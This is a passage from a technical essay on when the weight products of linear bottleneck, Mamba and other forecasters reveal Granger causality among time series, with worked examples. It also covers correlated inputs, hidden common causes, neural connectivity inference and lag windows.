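The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent, and a product of a K × d and a d × K matrix has rank at most d. If d is smaller than the rank of A, the bottleneck cannot represent A. Finding the best M under a limit on rank is known as reduced-rank regression. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026), in *On Reduced Rank Regression*, prove that three formulas for the solution are equivalent. One of them has a simple reading here:

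M_d = P_d A

P_d projects the ideal forecasts, A x(t−1), onto the d directions in which they vary most, which are the leading eigenvectors of A Γ_0 Aᵀ. Row i of M_d, which contains the scores of all edges into series i, is therefore a weighted mixture of the rows of A. If the forecasts of series i and series k tend to move together, some of the coefficients of series k enter row i.

A small example shows the damage. Series 1 and 2 are sources, independent white noise with variance 1. Series 3 and 4 are targets that depend on the sources one step earlier:

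x_3(t) = x_1(t−1) + e_3(t)

x_4(t) = x_1(t−1) + x_2(t−1) + e_4(t)

An ideal forecast requires two numbers, x_1 for series 3 and x_1 + x_2 for series 4, but a bottleneck of width 1 can carry only one. The best single number is 0.85 x_1 + 0.53 x_2, which the output weights multiply by 0.85 to predict series 3 and by 1.38 to predict series 4.

| Target | True coefficients on series 1 and 2 | Best rank-one fit |
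|---|---|---|
| Series 3 | (1, 0) | (0.72, 0.45) |
| Series 4 | (1, 1) | (1.17, 0.72) |

The absent edge 2 → 3 scores 0.45. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so sampling error can't explain the score. The rank-one fit with this false edge has a total squared error 0.38 above that of an ideal forecaster. A rank-one fit without it would have to either leave out series 2 as a predictor or make no prediction of series 3, and either would add 1 instead, so minimising prediction error favours the false edge.

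The real edges still score higher in this example, so the AUROC is 1, but only because of the coefficients chosen. If series 4 depends on series 2 with a coefficient of 2 instead of 1, the best fit for series 3 becomes (0.28, 0.45), and the false edge 2 → 3 scores higher than the real edge 1 → 3.

Two hidden units would be enough for these four series because A has rank 2. The chain 1 → 2 → 3 needs three hidden units because each of its series also depends on its own past. The table gives the exact scores for the chain after standardising the series, again with unlimited data.

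| Edge | Width 3 | Width 2 | Width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 (real) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 2 → 3 (real) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1 → 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 3 → 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

Reducing the width from 3 to 2 raises the total prediction error by less than 2 per cent, yet all four absent edges get a positive score. Someone who chose the width by forecasting accuracy could easily choose 2. At width 1, the error rises by about a third, and the indirect influence 1 → 3 scores higher than a real edge.

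Slowly changing series are a particularly hard case because each one is predicted mostly by its own last value. A is then close to the identity matrix, and M_d is close to P_d. P_d is a symmetric projection, so the edge from series 2 to series 5 will score about as high as the edge from 5 to 2. The scores mostly show which series vary together and give little information about direction.

All these calculations assume that training finds the best solution, and there is good reason to expect this for linear networks. *Higher Order Reduced Rank Regression* (2025) proves that the reduced-rank solution is the only strict local minimum, so training should not get stuck at a worse solution. Adding more linear layers does not change the optimum. *Global optimality conditions for deep neural networks* (2017) observes that the error of a deep linear network depends only on the product of all its layers,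 and the narrowest layer limits the rank of that product.

According to *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019), a two-layer linear network that starts from very small weights and trains in small steps learns its components one after another. Under certain assumptions, it passes through the reduced-rank solutions in order of increasing rank. Even a bottleneck with d ≥ K can therefore produce the false edges of a narrow one if training stops too early.

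Ghosh, Das and Ekbal (2026) argue more broadly in *CauFR-TS* that a shared encoder entangles distinct causal mechanisms, so that the structure can no longer be identified, and they give each series its own encoder instead. In the linear case, sharing does no harm by itself. A bottleneck with d ≥ K shares all its hidden units among all the targets, and its product still equals A. The false edges appear only when d < K.

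### Gates, states and nonlinear layers

Between the input and output matrices of a Mamba model, an LSTM or a transformer there is a good deal of machinery that the weight product leaves out. A linear state-space model, the simplest relative of Mamba, shows what this omission costs. It keeps a hidden state s that it updates at every step:

s(t) = F s(t−1) + W_in x(t−1)

x̂(t) = W_out s(t)

Here F determines how much of the old state survives. Following an input through the updates shows that x_j(t−1−k) affects the forecast of series i through entry (i, j) of

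W_out F^k W_in

For k = 0 this is the weight product. So in the linear state-space model, the product correctly gives the model's response to the latest values but leaves out every effect that arrives through the state. According to Elvira, when the forecaster is ideal, series j fails to Granger-cause series i only if the entry is zero for every k from 0 to n − 1, where n is the number of state variables. A zero in the weight product satisfies one of these n conditions.

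In Mamba, the matrices that update the state, feed the input into it and read the output from it can all change from one time step to the next, as in the recurrence given by *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025). In *MambaSL* (2026), learned functions of the current input set the step size and the matrices for writing to the state and reading from it. This lets the model store some inputs and forget others, but even its response to the latest values is no longer W_out W_in.

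The earlier network has input weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, −1), so its weight product is 0. If layers between these weights multiply the two hidden units by 0.9 and 0.1, the forecast moves by 0.8 when the input moves by 1, and the readout misses a strong dependence. If they multiply both units by zero, the input has no effect, whatever the input and output weights are. In Mamba these factors depend on the data, so both situations can occur in the same model at different times.

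LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, have gates that depend on the current input and the previous hidden values. The gates determine how much the memory keeps, takes in and passes on. A transformer computes attention weights from the input, uses them to mix information from different time steps, and then applies nonlinear layers. W_in and W_out don't include the gate values, the attention weights or the nonlinear layers.

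For nonlinear forecasters, *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* defines series j as Granger non-causal for series i if the function that predicts i gives the same value whatever the past of j was. This definition does not refer to weights. One can check it from a single entry of M in a wide linear bottleneck, but a model with gates and nonlinear layers requires examining the function itself.

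### The architecture test

If the weight product works because of least squares, then Mamba should have no advantage over a plain linear bottleneck. Lade and colleagues tested this with five architectures (linear, Mamba, transformer, LSTM and a multilayer perceptron, a basic network of stacked nonlinear layers) on six synthetic datasets. They matched the capacity of the models and ran each with ten random seeds. The linear bottleneck matched or beat Mamba on every dataset. They print the AUROC for four of the six, as mean ± standard deviation over the seeds:

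| Dataset | Series | Linear bottleneck | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR(1), chain | 5 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| VAR(1), random graph | 10 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.08 |
| Regime switching | 3 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.24 |

The linear results on the two VAR(1) datasets are what the derivation predicts, so they are mainly a check of the algebra. The useful finding is that nothing specific to Mamba is needed to explain its good scores on the same data. Lade and colleagues conclude that the apparent emergence of causal structure is "low-rank lag-1 regression", and that Mamba "achieves the same estimator at higher parameter cost". The first claim fits the numbers well, but the second goes too far. On the Lorenz data, Mamba's product is at chance while the linear one is near 0.94, so the two can hardly be the same estimator there.

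The 0.94 in the Lorenz row may not be good evidence that linear weights recover nonlinear causes. The dataset is presumably the three-variable Lorenz system of 1963. Elvira notes that the graph of the simplest discrete version of that system contains every possible edge except 3 → 1. AUROC therefore compares five real edges with one absent edge, and each run's score is the share of the five that rank above the absent one. A run can score high because the coefficient for that one edge is small.

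A linear model should do worse than 0.94 on this system. Reversing the signs of series 1 and 2 together leaves the equations unchanged, and over a long run this symmetry makes the best linear coefficients for 3 → 2, 1 → 3 and 2 → 3 zero. The coefficient for the absent edge, 3 → 1, is also zero. Only the two edges between series 1 and 2 have nonzero coefficients, so the other three real edges would tie with the absent one and the AUROC would be 0.7.

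Uneven estimation error probably explains the higher score. The equation for series 1 is linear, so a linear model fits it almost perfectly, and the accidental coefficient for 3 → 1 is tiny. The model fits the other two equations badly, which leaves larger accidental coefficients on real edges. If that is right, part of the linear bottleneck's success on Lorenz comes from fitting some equations poorly.

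### From Granger causality to the causal graph

Even a perfect measurement of Granger causality shows only whether one series helps predict another. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) stresses that Granger causality "is not causality in the interventionist or counterfactual sense". Inferring causality in either of those senses requires assumptions about how the data arose.

Wang and colleagues state such assumptions and prove what follows from them. In their setting, the value of each series comes from an equation

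x_i(t) = f_i(parents of i, U_t, N_i(t))

The parents are the past values that directly cause x_i(t), U_t stands for unobserved processes, and N_i(t) is independent noise. Reading the equations causally also requires treating each as a separate mechanism, so that an intervention on one series replaces only that series' equation. Elvira applies the same requirement to state-space models.

The theorem uses the probability density p of the next value given the past. For each series j and lag ℓ, define

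H_ij^(ℓ) = E[(∂ log p(x_i(t) | past) / ∂x_j(t−ℓ))²]

The derivative measures how the distribution of the next value responds to a small change in one past value. Its average square is zero only if the distribution never responds. By the theorem, under four assumptions and some technical conditions on smoothness, x_j(t−ℓ) is a direct cause of x_i(t) if and only if H_ij^(ℓ) > 0.

Conditional exogeneity requires the hidden influences U_t to be independent of all other past values once the values of the true parents are known. This is weaker than requiring that nothing relevant is hidden. For example, the assumption allows for unobserved news that moves two share prices on the same day and has no further effect, because past prices carry no information about it. A hidden influence that persists from day to day usually violates the assumption, because yesterday's value of one series then carries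 information about what is driving another today.

Every cause must also act at a lag of at least one time step, so there can be no instantaneous effects. Suppose w affects x after one step and x affects y within the same step. The forecaster does not see the current x when it predicts y, so past values of w improve the prediction, and w appears to be a direct cause of y. Whether an effect counts as instantaneous depends on the sampling rate.

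The lag window has to be long enough to include all the true parents. If a cause acts after ten steps and the model receives only the last five values, the causal value is not an input. The model then has no derivative with respect to it, and other series may act as proxies for it.

Faithfulness rules out causes that leave no statistical trace. For example, y might copy a fair coin toss when x is 1 and take the opposite value when x is 0. Changing x would then change y on every toss, but y is heads half the time whatever x is, so x doesn't help a forecaster that has no data on the coin. Wang and colleagues argue that such exact cancellations almost never occur, because any small change in the parameters destroys them. That's reasonable with unlimited data, but in a short recording, an effect that almost cancels is about as hard to detect as one that cancels exactly.

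Kinnear and Mazumdar use cancelling paths to make two-series tests fail. Those paths cause no problem here, because the theorem takes the pasts of all the series into account at once.

The proof has two cases. If x_j(t−ℓ) is not a parent of x_i(t), conditional exogeneity implies that the distribution of x_i(t) depends on the past only through its parents, so the derivative is zero. If x_j(t−ℓ) is a parent, conditioning on all the other past values does not block its direct arrow to x_i(t), so faithfulness guarantees that some dependence remains and H_ij^(ℓ) is positive.

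H_ij^(ℓ) is a property of the true distribution, and a trained model is only a way to estimate it. The argument therefore does not involve weights or transformers. Wang and colleagues say that any model that fits the conditional distribution will do, so their theorem is more general than their paper's title. They don't use the transformer's attention weights as a graph, because deep layers mix the inputs so thoroughly that a large attention weight need not mean a large effect.

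The link to the weight product appears when the noise is Gaussian with constant variance σ². Then H_ij^(ℓ) = G_ij^(ℓ) / σ², where

G_ij^(ℓ) = E[(∂f_i / ∂x_j(t−ℓ))²]

and f_i is now the function that gives the mean of the next value. For a VAR(1) this derivative is the constant A_ij, so G_ij is A_ij². The square root of G_ij is |A_ij|, which is exactly the score S_ij from a wide, fully trained linear bottleneck. In that one case the theorem applies to the weight product too.

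For other models, the weight product and Granger causality can disagree completely. In the earlier example where x_i(t) is |x_j(t−1)| plus noise, G_ij is 1 but the ReLU network's weight product is zero.

Gradients can also fall short of the theorem's full result. H_ij^(ℓ) detects even a cause that changes only the variance of the next value, as in the GARCH models of financial volatility that *Granger Causality in Extremes* mentions. But Wang and colleagues train with squared error for simplicity, and a model trained that way learns only the mean. The theorem also requires the past values to have a smooth joint density. Noise-free simulations such as the standard Lorenz-96, one of the most popular tests of such methods, do not meet this condition.

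### Conditions to check, in order

If the first five conditions hold, the weight product measures Granger causality among the recorded series. Reading the result as a causal graph also requires the last three, which are worth checking only if the first five hold.

1. Only linear maps lie between the inputs and the predictions, and the product includes all of them. For any other model, examine the function instead.
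2. The bottleneck is at least as wide as the rank of the true coefficient matrix. Since nobody knows that rank in advance, use d ≥ K.
3. Training has converged. To check this for a model with one lag, calculate Γ_1 Γ_0⁻¹ from the training data and compare it with W_out W_in. A clear difference means that training stopped too early, that a penalty shrank the weights or that the bottleneck is too narrow.
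4. The series follow a linear VAR, the model receives every lag at which one series acts on another, and measurement noise is small.
5. The recording is long enough for the errors in the scores to be small compared with the real coefficients. The standard errors from ordinary least squares give a reasonable idea of their size.
6. Any hidden influence satisfies conditional exogeneity. The recorded data alone cannot establish this, so it takes knowledge of the system.
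7. No series affects another within a single sampling interval.
8. Every direct cause changes the distribution of its effect, by enough to detect in the available data.

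## Correlated inputs and hidden common causes

A recording long enough to estimate the weights of unrelated series can be far too short when two of the series move together. The learned weights may then not reliably show which of the two is useful for the forecast. If one input is an exact function of another, no amount of data will separate them. A hidden common cause is worse because it can produce a clear, stable edge that passes every check on the recorded series.

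### Strong but imperfect correlation

Take two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each with variance 1, and let r be the correlation between them. A linear forecaster uses both to predict a target whose noise also has variance 1. With T time points, the least-squares estimate of either coefficient has a standard error of

1 / √(T (1 − r²))

Here 1 − r² is the share of x_1's variance that x_2 cannot predict, and only that share helps separate the two coefficients. The variance of each estimate is therefore 1/(1 − r²) times as large as with uncorrelated inputs. Statisticians call this ratio the variance inflation factor.

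Suppose x_1 is a real cause with a coefficient of 0.3, and x_2 has no effect. The last column of the table gives the chance, for T = 500, that the spurious edge from x_2 scores higher than the real edge from x_1.

| Correlation r | Variance inflation | Standard error | Chance of the wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.045 | below 0.001% |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.052 | 0.04% |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 0.10 | 7% |
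| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.14 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.32 | 32% |

At r = 0.99, it would take about 25,000 points to bring the standard error back to 0.045.

If one coefficient is estimated too high, the other is estimated too low by nearly the same amount. At r = 0.99, the sum of the coefficients has a standard error of only 0.045, but their difference has one of 0.63. A forecaster can therefore estimate the pair's combined contribution quite precisely but learn very little about each input's share. Forecasts depend mostly on the sum, so this uncertainty hardly affects them. Estimating two coefficients from 500 points raises the expected forecast error by about 0.4 per cent, whatever the correlation, so good forecasts give no sign that the individual coefficients are unreliable.

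Hertz, Roudi and Tyrcha (2011), in *Ising Models for Inferring Network Structure From Spike Data*, describe the same effect for any number of inputs. In their model, each on-off neuron fires with a probability that depends on the weighted activity of the others one step earlier. The weights are most uncertain along combinations of inputs that hardly vary, such as the difference between two similar series. Estimating the weights requires dividing by the variance of each combination, so small errors along these combinations grow into large weights. Hertz and colleagues conclude that the connections their fast approximation identifies as large are exactly the ones whose estimates are most uncertain, which is a problem for a readout that keeps the largest scores.

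Pairwise correlations are the obvious first check, but they can miss a dependence among three or more series. The variance inflation factor can detect it. For each input, the factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that input's variance that all the others together can predict. For example, let x_1 and x_2 be independent with variance 1, and let x_3 be their sum plus independent noise of variance 0.02. No pair has a correlation above 0.71, yet the variance inflation factor of x_3 is 101. These factors are the diagonal entries of the inverse of the correlation matrix, so one line of code can compute them.

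Another symptom is a pair of similar series whose large weights have opposite signs and change a good deal when the model is refitted to resampled data. For time series, the resampling should draw blocks of consecutive points, to preserve the dependence between neighbouring values. Refitting with new random seeds is no substitute for resampling. As long as r is below 1, a single weight product minimizes the training error of a wide linear bottleneck, and training will reach it from every seed if it runs long enough. Different seeds can therefore give identical estimates even when another recording would have given a quite different one.

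Penalties on the weights also make results look more stable than they are. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients to the mean squared error, which tends to spread weight across similar inputs. With unlimited data, r = 0.99 and a multiplier of 0.1, it estimates true coefficients of 0.3 and 0 as 0.16 and 0.13. With 500 points, the standard error of each estimate falls from 0.32 to about 0.04 under ridge, so resamples agree closely. But if the inputs are standardised, ridge shrinks the difference between the two coefficients without changing its sign, so the ranking is the same as under least squares and the chance of getting it wrong remains 32 per cent.

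Lasso penalises the sum of absolute coefficients. Splitting a weight between two inputs, with the same sign on each, doesn't reduce this penalty, so Lasso tends to concentrate the weight on the input that happens to correlate better with the target. With 500 points and r = 0.99 again, a Lasso that minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.05 times the sum of absolute coefficients keeps only the real cause in about 53 per cent of recordings, only the spurious one in 19 per cent, and both in 28 per cent. A sparse graph from a single fit doesn't show this uncertainty.

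Lasso is much more useful when the inputs are only weakly correlated. *A Bayesian Approach for Inferring Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Fluorescent Imaging Data* (Mishchencko, Vogelstein and Paninski, 2011) simulated 50 weakly coupled neurons and a microscope that films them lighting up as they fire. Adding a Lasso penalty when estimating the connections raised the squared correlation between the estimated and true weights from 0.64 to 0.85.

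Dropping one series of a suspicious pair and refitting is a better test than either penalty. In the example with r = 0.99, dropping x_2 does not raise the error, and dropping x_1 raises it by only 0.2 per cent, because x_2 takes its place with a coefficient of 0.297. Dropping both raises it by 9 per cent. These results support an edge from the pair to the target, but they don't show which member is responsible.

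When many inputs are similar, dropping them one at a time can make all of them look useless, so they have to be tested in groups. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, predicted the activity of each of 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus from the activity of other neurons at the same moment. For the typical neuron, 214 inputs explained over 90 per cent of the variability. In simulated removals, a neuron could lose nearly 90 per cent of its inputs before the information it received from them dropped noticeably.

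### Exact dependence

Some series are exactly dependent by construction, such as a total and all its parts, or one temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Their covariance matrix Γ_0 has no inverse, so the formula Γ_1 Γ_0⁻¹ is undefined. Two climate indices that record the same signal are nearly dependent.

If x_2 is a copy of x_1, weights of 0.8 and 0 give the same forecasts as 0 and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, or 100.8 and −100. The pair that training produces depends on the initial weights. In a forecaster with a single layer of weights, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step because the inputs are equal. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its random initial value.

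Large random starting weights thus make the scores vary from seed to seed, a useful symptom. If the starting weights are close to zero, however, every seed ends near 0.4 and 0.4. Resamples also give matching results, but in both cases only because the training method breaks the tie the same way each time. A more reliable check is to calculate the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are the variances along its independent directions. An eigenvalue of zero means some combination of the inputs never varies, so its weight is arbitrary.

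*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses exact dependence to test attribution methods, which score how much each input contributes to a prediction. It considers a single series and models that predict its third value from the first two, x(1) and x(2). The models are

f_1 = β x(2)

f_2 = β x(2) + γ x(1)

f_3 = β x(2) + γ (x(2) − δ x(1))

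where β, γ and δ are nonzero constants. For f_1 and f_2, the data follow x(2) = δ x(1) + noise, so the two inputs are correlated but distinct. For f_3 there is no noise, and x(2) equals δ x(1) exactly. The bracket in f_3 is then always zero, so f_1 and f_3 make the same prediction on all data that can occur. Their derivatives with respect to x(1) are nevertheless different: zero for f_1 and −γδ for f_3.

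The table gives the score of x(1) under each model. According to the paper, a correct method should give zero for f_1 and f_3 and a positive number for f_2.

| Type | Method | f_1 | f_2 | f_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-type and related | KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| | TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| | ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| | TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
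| | Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| | Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Replacement from context | WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All eight methods in the upper two groups give x(1) a positive score under f_3. The weight product would too, because in a linear model the derivative of a prediction with respect to an input is the corresponding entry of W_out W_in. Saliency is the absolute value of that derivative, and its scores of 0.50 and 0.25 imply that γ and δ both have absolute value 0.5. A linear bottleneck that had learned f_3 would therefore give x(1) a score of 0.25, and one that had learned f_1 would give it zero. The resulting graphs differ, but no recording could show which model is better.

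The eight failures are weaker evidence than they seem because several of these methods do the same calculation on a linear model. Integrated Gradients multiplies each coefficient by the input's distance from a baseline, and KernelSHAP multiplies it by the input's distance from its average. For a standard normal input, this distance averages about 0.8, so coefficients of 0.50 and 0.25 become average attributions of about 0.40 and 0.20.

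The paper's theorem on SHAP also conflicts with the paper's table. SHAP scores an input by the average change in the prediction when that input is added to different sets of other inputs. According to the theorem, SHAP must give x(1) a positive score under f_1 because x(1) is correlated with x(2), but the table shows a KernelSHAP score of 0.00. The table is right for the common version of SHAP, which fills in missing inputs while ignoring their correlations with the other inputs. The theorem's argument applies to the version that uses those correlations, which gives x(1) a positive score because it carries information about x(2).

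Zero may also not be the only correct score for x(1) under f_3. The paper draws an edge from an input to the forecast if the forecast still depends on that input when all the others are known. When x(2) equals δ x(1), either value determines the other, so this definition removes the edge from x(2) as well. The graph then has no edges into the forecast, although the two inputs together determine it completely. It is better to conclude that such data cannot support separate scores for the two inputs.

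WinIT, Dynamask and FIT replace an input with values that are plausible given its context, which explains their zeros under f_3. The same approach makes them less accurate under f_2, where x(1) has a real effect with a coefficient of 0.5. WinIT and FIT don't detect this effect at all, and the paper reports that Dynamask does, based on a score of 0.01.

Before training a model for a readout, an analyst can remove the redundancy by dropping one of the parts if the total is present and merging duplicates into one series. The analyst can then check that the smallest eigenvalue is clearly above zero. The resulting graph has fewer nodes, but each remaining weight has a definite best value.

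### A hidden common cause

Removing redundant series does nothing about a series that nobody recorded. Let z be white noise, which means that its values are independent of one another, and let it reach x after one step and y after two:

x(t) = z(t−1) + n_x(t)

y(t) = z(t−2) + n_y(t)

The noises n_x and n_y are also white, and all three sources have variance 1. Neither x nor y affects the other, but x(t−1) contains z(t−2), which also enters y(t), so x(t−1) helps predict y(t).

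If z is missing from the records, the regression of y(t) on x(t−1) has a coefficient equal to their covariance divided by the variance of x(t−1), which is 1/2. Using x lowers the error variance when forecasting y from 2 to 1.5, and adding further lags of x or y does not change the coefficient. The coefficient for predicting x(t) from y(t−1) is zero. A wide linear bottleneck will therefore show an edge from x to y and none in the reverse direction, as will the gradients of any good forecaster, including a transformer.

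None of the checks for correlated inputs helps here. The correlation between x and y at the same moment is zero, so the variance inflation factor is 1. Different seeds and resamples give nearly the same weights. With 500 points, the standard error is about 0.04, and more data only makes the weights look more certain. Dropping x makes the forecast of y worse, as it would if x caused y.

If the noises are Gaussian, no test on x and y alone can detect the problem. For a second system, where x does cause y, let x be white noise with variance 2 and let y(t) = 0.5 x(t−1) + e(t), where e has variance 1.5. The two systems have the same covariances at every lag, and for Gaussian series with mean zero, the covariances determine the joint distribution. The systems differ only under intervention. Forcing x up by 1 raises y by 0.5 one step later in the second system and has no effect on y in the first.

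This hidden cause violates conditional exogeneity, the assumption about hidden influences in the theorem of Wang and colleagues. Although z does not persist from one step to the next, its different delays in reaching x and y are enough to violate the assumption. If z reached both at the same step, there would be no false edge between x and y, and their forecast errors would have a correlation of 0.5. A clear correlation between forecast errors is therefore a useful sign of a hidden common cause, although an effect within one sampling interval can also produce it. Uncorrelated errors do not rule out a hidden common cause, since the errors in the example with different delays are uncorrelated.

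Recording z solves the problem only if the measurement is accurate and the model uses the right lag. If z is measured without noise and z(t−2) is among the inputs, the coefficient of x falls to zero. If the measurement contains noise of variance 1, the coefficient falls only from 0.5 to 0.33, because x still adds information about the true value of z. A model that receives only the latest values gets z(t−1), which does not help predict y(t), so the false edge keeps its full coefficient of 0.5.

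A shared input is easier to correct for when it follows a known rhythm. Hertz and colleagues simulated 20 neurons under a common drive that rose and fell every 100 steps. When they assumed a constant drive, they systematically overestimated the connections, because the neurons all became more active together and so seemed to excite one another. They then calculated each neuron's average activity at each step from 100 repeated runs, and measured correlations around these changing averages. The new estimates were almost equal to the true connections. Subtracting each calendar month's average from a climate series removes the seasonal cycle in the same way, but it cannot remove a hidden influence that follows no known schedule.

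### Connections inferred from neural activity

Neuroscientists face the forecaster's problem on a larger scale. They record when neurons fire, fit a model that predicts each neuron's activity from the past activity of the others, and interpret the weights as connections between neurons. One of the formulas Hertz and colleagues use is Γ_1 Γ_0⁻¹ with each row rescaled. Tests on simulated networks, where the true connections are known, show when this inference is reliable.

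Synchronised activity is a serious obstacle to inferring connections from learned weights. Mishchencko and colleagues added a few "command" neurons to their simulation, with connections strong enough to drive the rest of the network. Many neurons then fired together, and the estimated weights no longer represented the true connections, even the weak ones. They attribute this to the correlation between inputs and expect that much more data may be needed.

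In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) found that even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every neuron tend to infer connections between unconnected neurons whose activity is highly correlated. These errors occur because the fitted model doesn't match the real dynamics. According to a Medical Xpress (2020) news report on the study, the simulated networks shared one wiring plan, a ring, but had weak, medium or strong connections. When the connections were strong, the network formed patterns of activity, and the methods inferred links between unconnected neurons.

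Correlation between inputs can magnify the error caused by a mismatch between the model and the data. In the earlier example with inputs x_1 and x_2, only x_1 has an effect, with a coefficient of 0.3. Suppose x_1 is now measured with noise of variance 0.05, x_2 is measured without noise, and the fitted model ignores the noise. With unlimited data and a correlation of r = 0.5, the fitted coefficients are 0.28 for x_1 and 0.01 for x_2, which is close to the truth. At r = 0.99 they are 0.09 and 0.21, so the input with no effect gets more than twice the weight of the real cause. A longer recording would not correct this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

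Das and Fiete suggest suppressing the network's activity with a simple external input and fitting the model to data recorded in this unusual state. An earlier version of their work, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, also proposes injecting strong noise. Under either remedy, neurons that are normally correlated may behave differently from each other, but both remedies require intervening in the system. Someone with an archive of share prices can at most look for periods in which two usually similar series diverged.

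It is less clear how often real brains are in the difficult regime. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity across brain areas* reports that a network model could match the statistics of brain recordings only if its recurrent connections were strong. But strong connections do not always produce synchrony, and several results for less synchronised networks are encouraging. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons from simulated spiking activity* recovered the wiring of a simulated network of 1,000 neurons under ideal conditions and misclassified under 1 per cent of connections.

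Unrecorded neurons do not always ruin the result either. Hertz and colleagues simulated a realistic network of 1,000 neurons and fitted their model to 50 inhibitory ones at a time. They chose an easy case, since inhibitory connections were the strongest in the network and the selected neurons fired often. Even with 95 per cent of the network hidden, one of their approximate methods had a false positive rate of 5.6 per cent and a false negative rate of 7.2 per cent.

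In *Circumstantial evidence and explanatory models for synapses in large-scale spike recordings*, Stevenson (2023) argues that the problem is less serious than Das and Fiete suggest. A typical connection raises the receiving neuron's chance of firing by about 5 percentage points. A hidden neuron that connects two neurons indirectly, or drives both, would then produce an effect of roughly 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percentage points. Imitating one direct connection would take many such hidden neurons with closely matched delays.

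Timing can also help distinguish a direct connection from common input. A direct connection acts within about 10 milliseconds and its effect lasts less than 3 milliseconds, whereas common input usually makes two neurons fire at the same moment. Stevenson adds evidence from anatomy and from the shape of each neuron's electrical signal. These checks work well for neurons, but they depend on decades of knowledge about synapses. In most other fields, researchers don't know in advance how quickly a direct effect should appear or how strong it should be.

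If a hidden input can take any form, even a perfect fit may leave the connections undetermined. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a model of the motor cortex with adjustable external inputs. Its solutions ranged from no recurrent connections to strong ones, with essentially the same error. Lynn found that fitted weights resemble real synapses in being sparse and directed, with a few very strong ones, but cautions that they may also reflect unobserved neurons. The resemblance therefore doesn't establish that the weights match real connections.

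*A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem in neural connectivity inference* (2013) proposes covering more of the system by recording many different small groups of neurons in turn, rather than all of them at once. The same idea could work for a linear forecaster, because each entry of Γ_0 and Γ_1 involves only two series. If every pair has been recorded together at some time, and the system has not changed in between, we can assemble the full matrices from the partial recordings.

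Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, show that connections can sometimes be recovered without recording the whole network. Their theory uses the fact that neurons smooth out rapid fluctuations in their input. If one connection weakens a fluctuation of frequency ω by a factor of about ω^(−p), a route of two connections weakens it by ω^(−2p). At high frequencies the direct connections therefore dominate:

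C_ij ≈ V_ij C_jj + C_ii V_ji*

C_ij describes how neurons i and j fluctuate together at a given frequency, V_ij is the effective connection from j to i, and the star marks a complex conjugate. A shared outside input passes through a connection to each of the two neurons, so its contribution also falls off as ω^(−2p). Because a connection acts only after a delay, the shape of the correlation over time distinguishes V_ij from V_ji.

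They tested the method on 1,000 simulated neurons, using 5.6 hours of activity from 200 of them. The correlation between true and recovered strengths was 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones.

The theory requires a large network in a steady state without strong collective patterns, so the failures under synchrony do not contradict it. Its ability to handle common input also depends on each series smoothing its inputs by responding to them gradually. In the example with z, neither x nor y does this, and the false edge is equally strong at every frequency. When the series do respond gradually, measurements must be frequent enough to detect the direct effect before the indirect ones arrive. Five hours of neural activity recorded at millisecond resolution meet that requirement, but monthly averages of sea temperature may not.

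## Lag structure and sampling rate

A recorded series can still act like a hidden common cause if the forecaster's window is too short to include the moment when the series acted, or if the measurements are too far apart to capture that moment.

### A window that is too short

Suppose z still reaches x after one step and y after two, but is now one of the recorded series. The basic readout of Lade and colleagues has a single lag, so the forecaster receives only the latest value of each series. But y(t) depends on z(t−2), which is one step too old to be included. The latest x also depends on z(t−2), so x gets the weight instead. The table gives the exact weights for unlimited data. The other three edges get zero in both fits.

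| Edge | One lag | Two lags |
|---|---|---|
| z → x (real) | 1 | 1 |
| z → y (real) | 0 | 1 |
| x → y | 0.5 | 0 |

The false x → y edge has the same weight as when z is not recorded. The one-lag graph is a chain, z → x → y, and nothing about it looks wrong. Anyone who relied on it would try to change y by changing x, which has no effect on y. The one-lag graph has an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 1 for the two-lag graph.

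A recurrent forecaster can avoid the false edge x → y and still miss the real edge z → y. For example, a linear state-space model can carry z in its hidden state for a step and so forecast y without x. But its weight product covers only the latest values and is zero for both edges.

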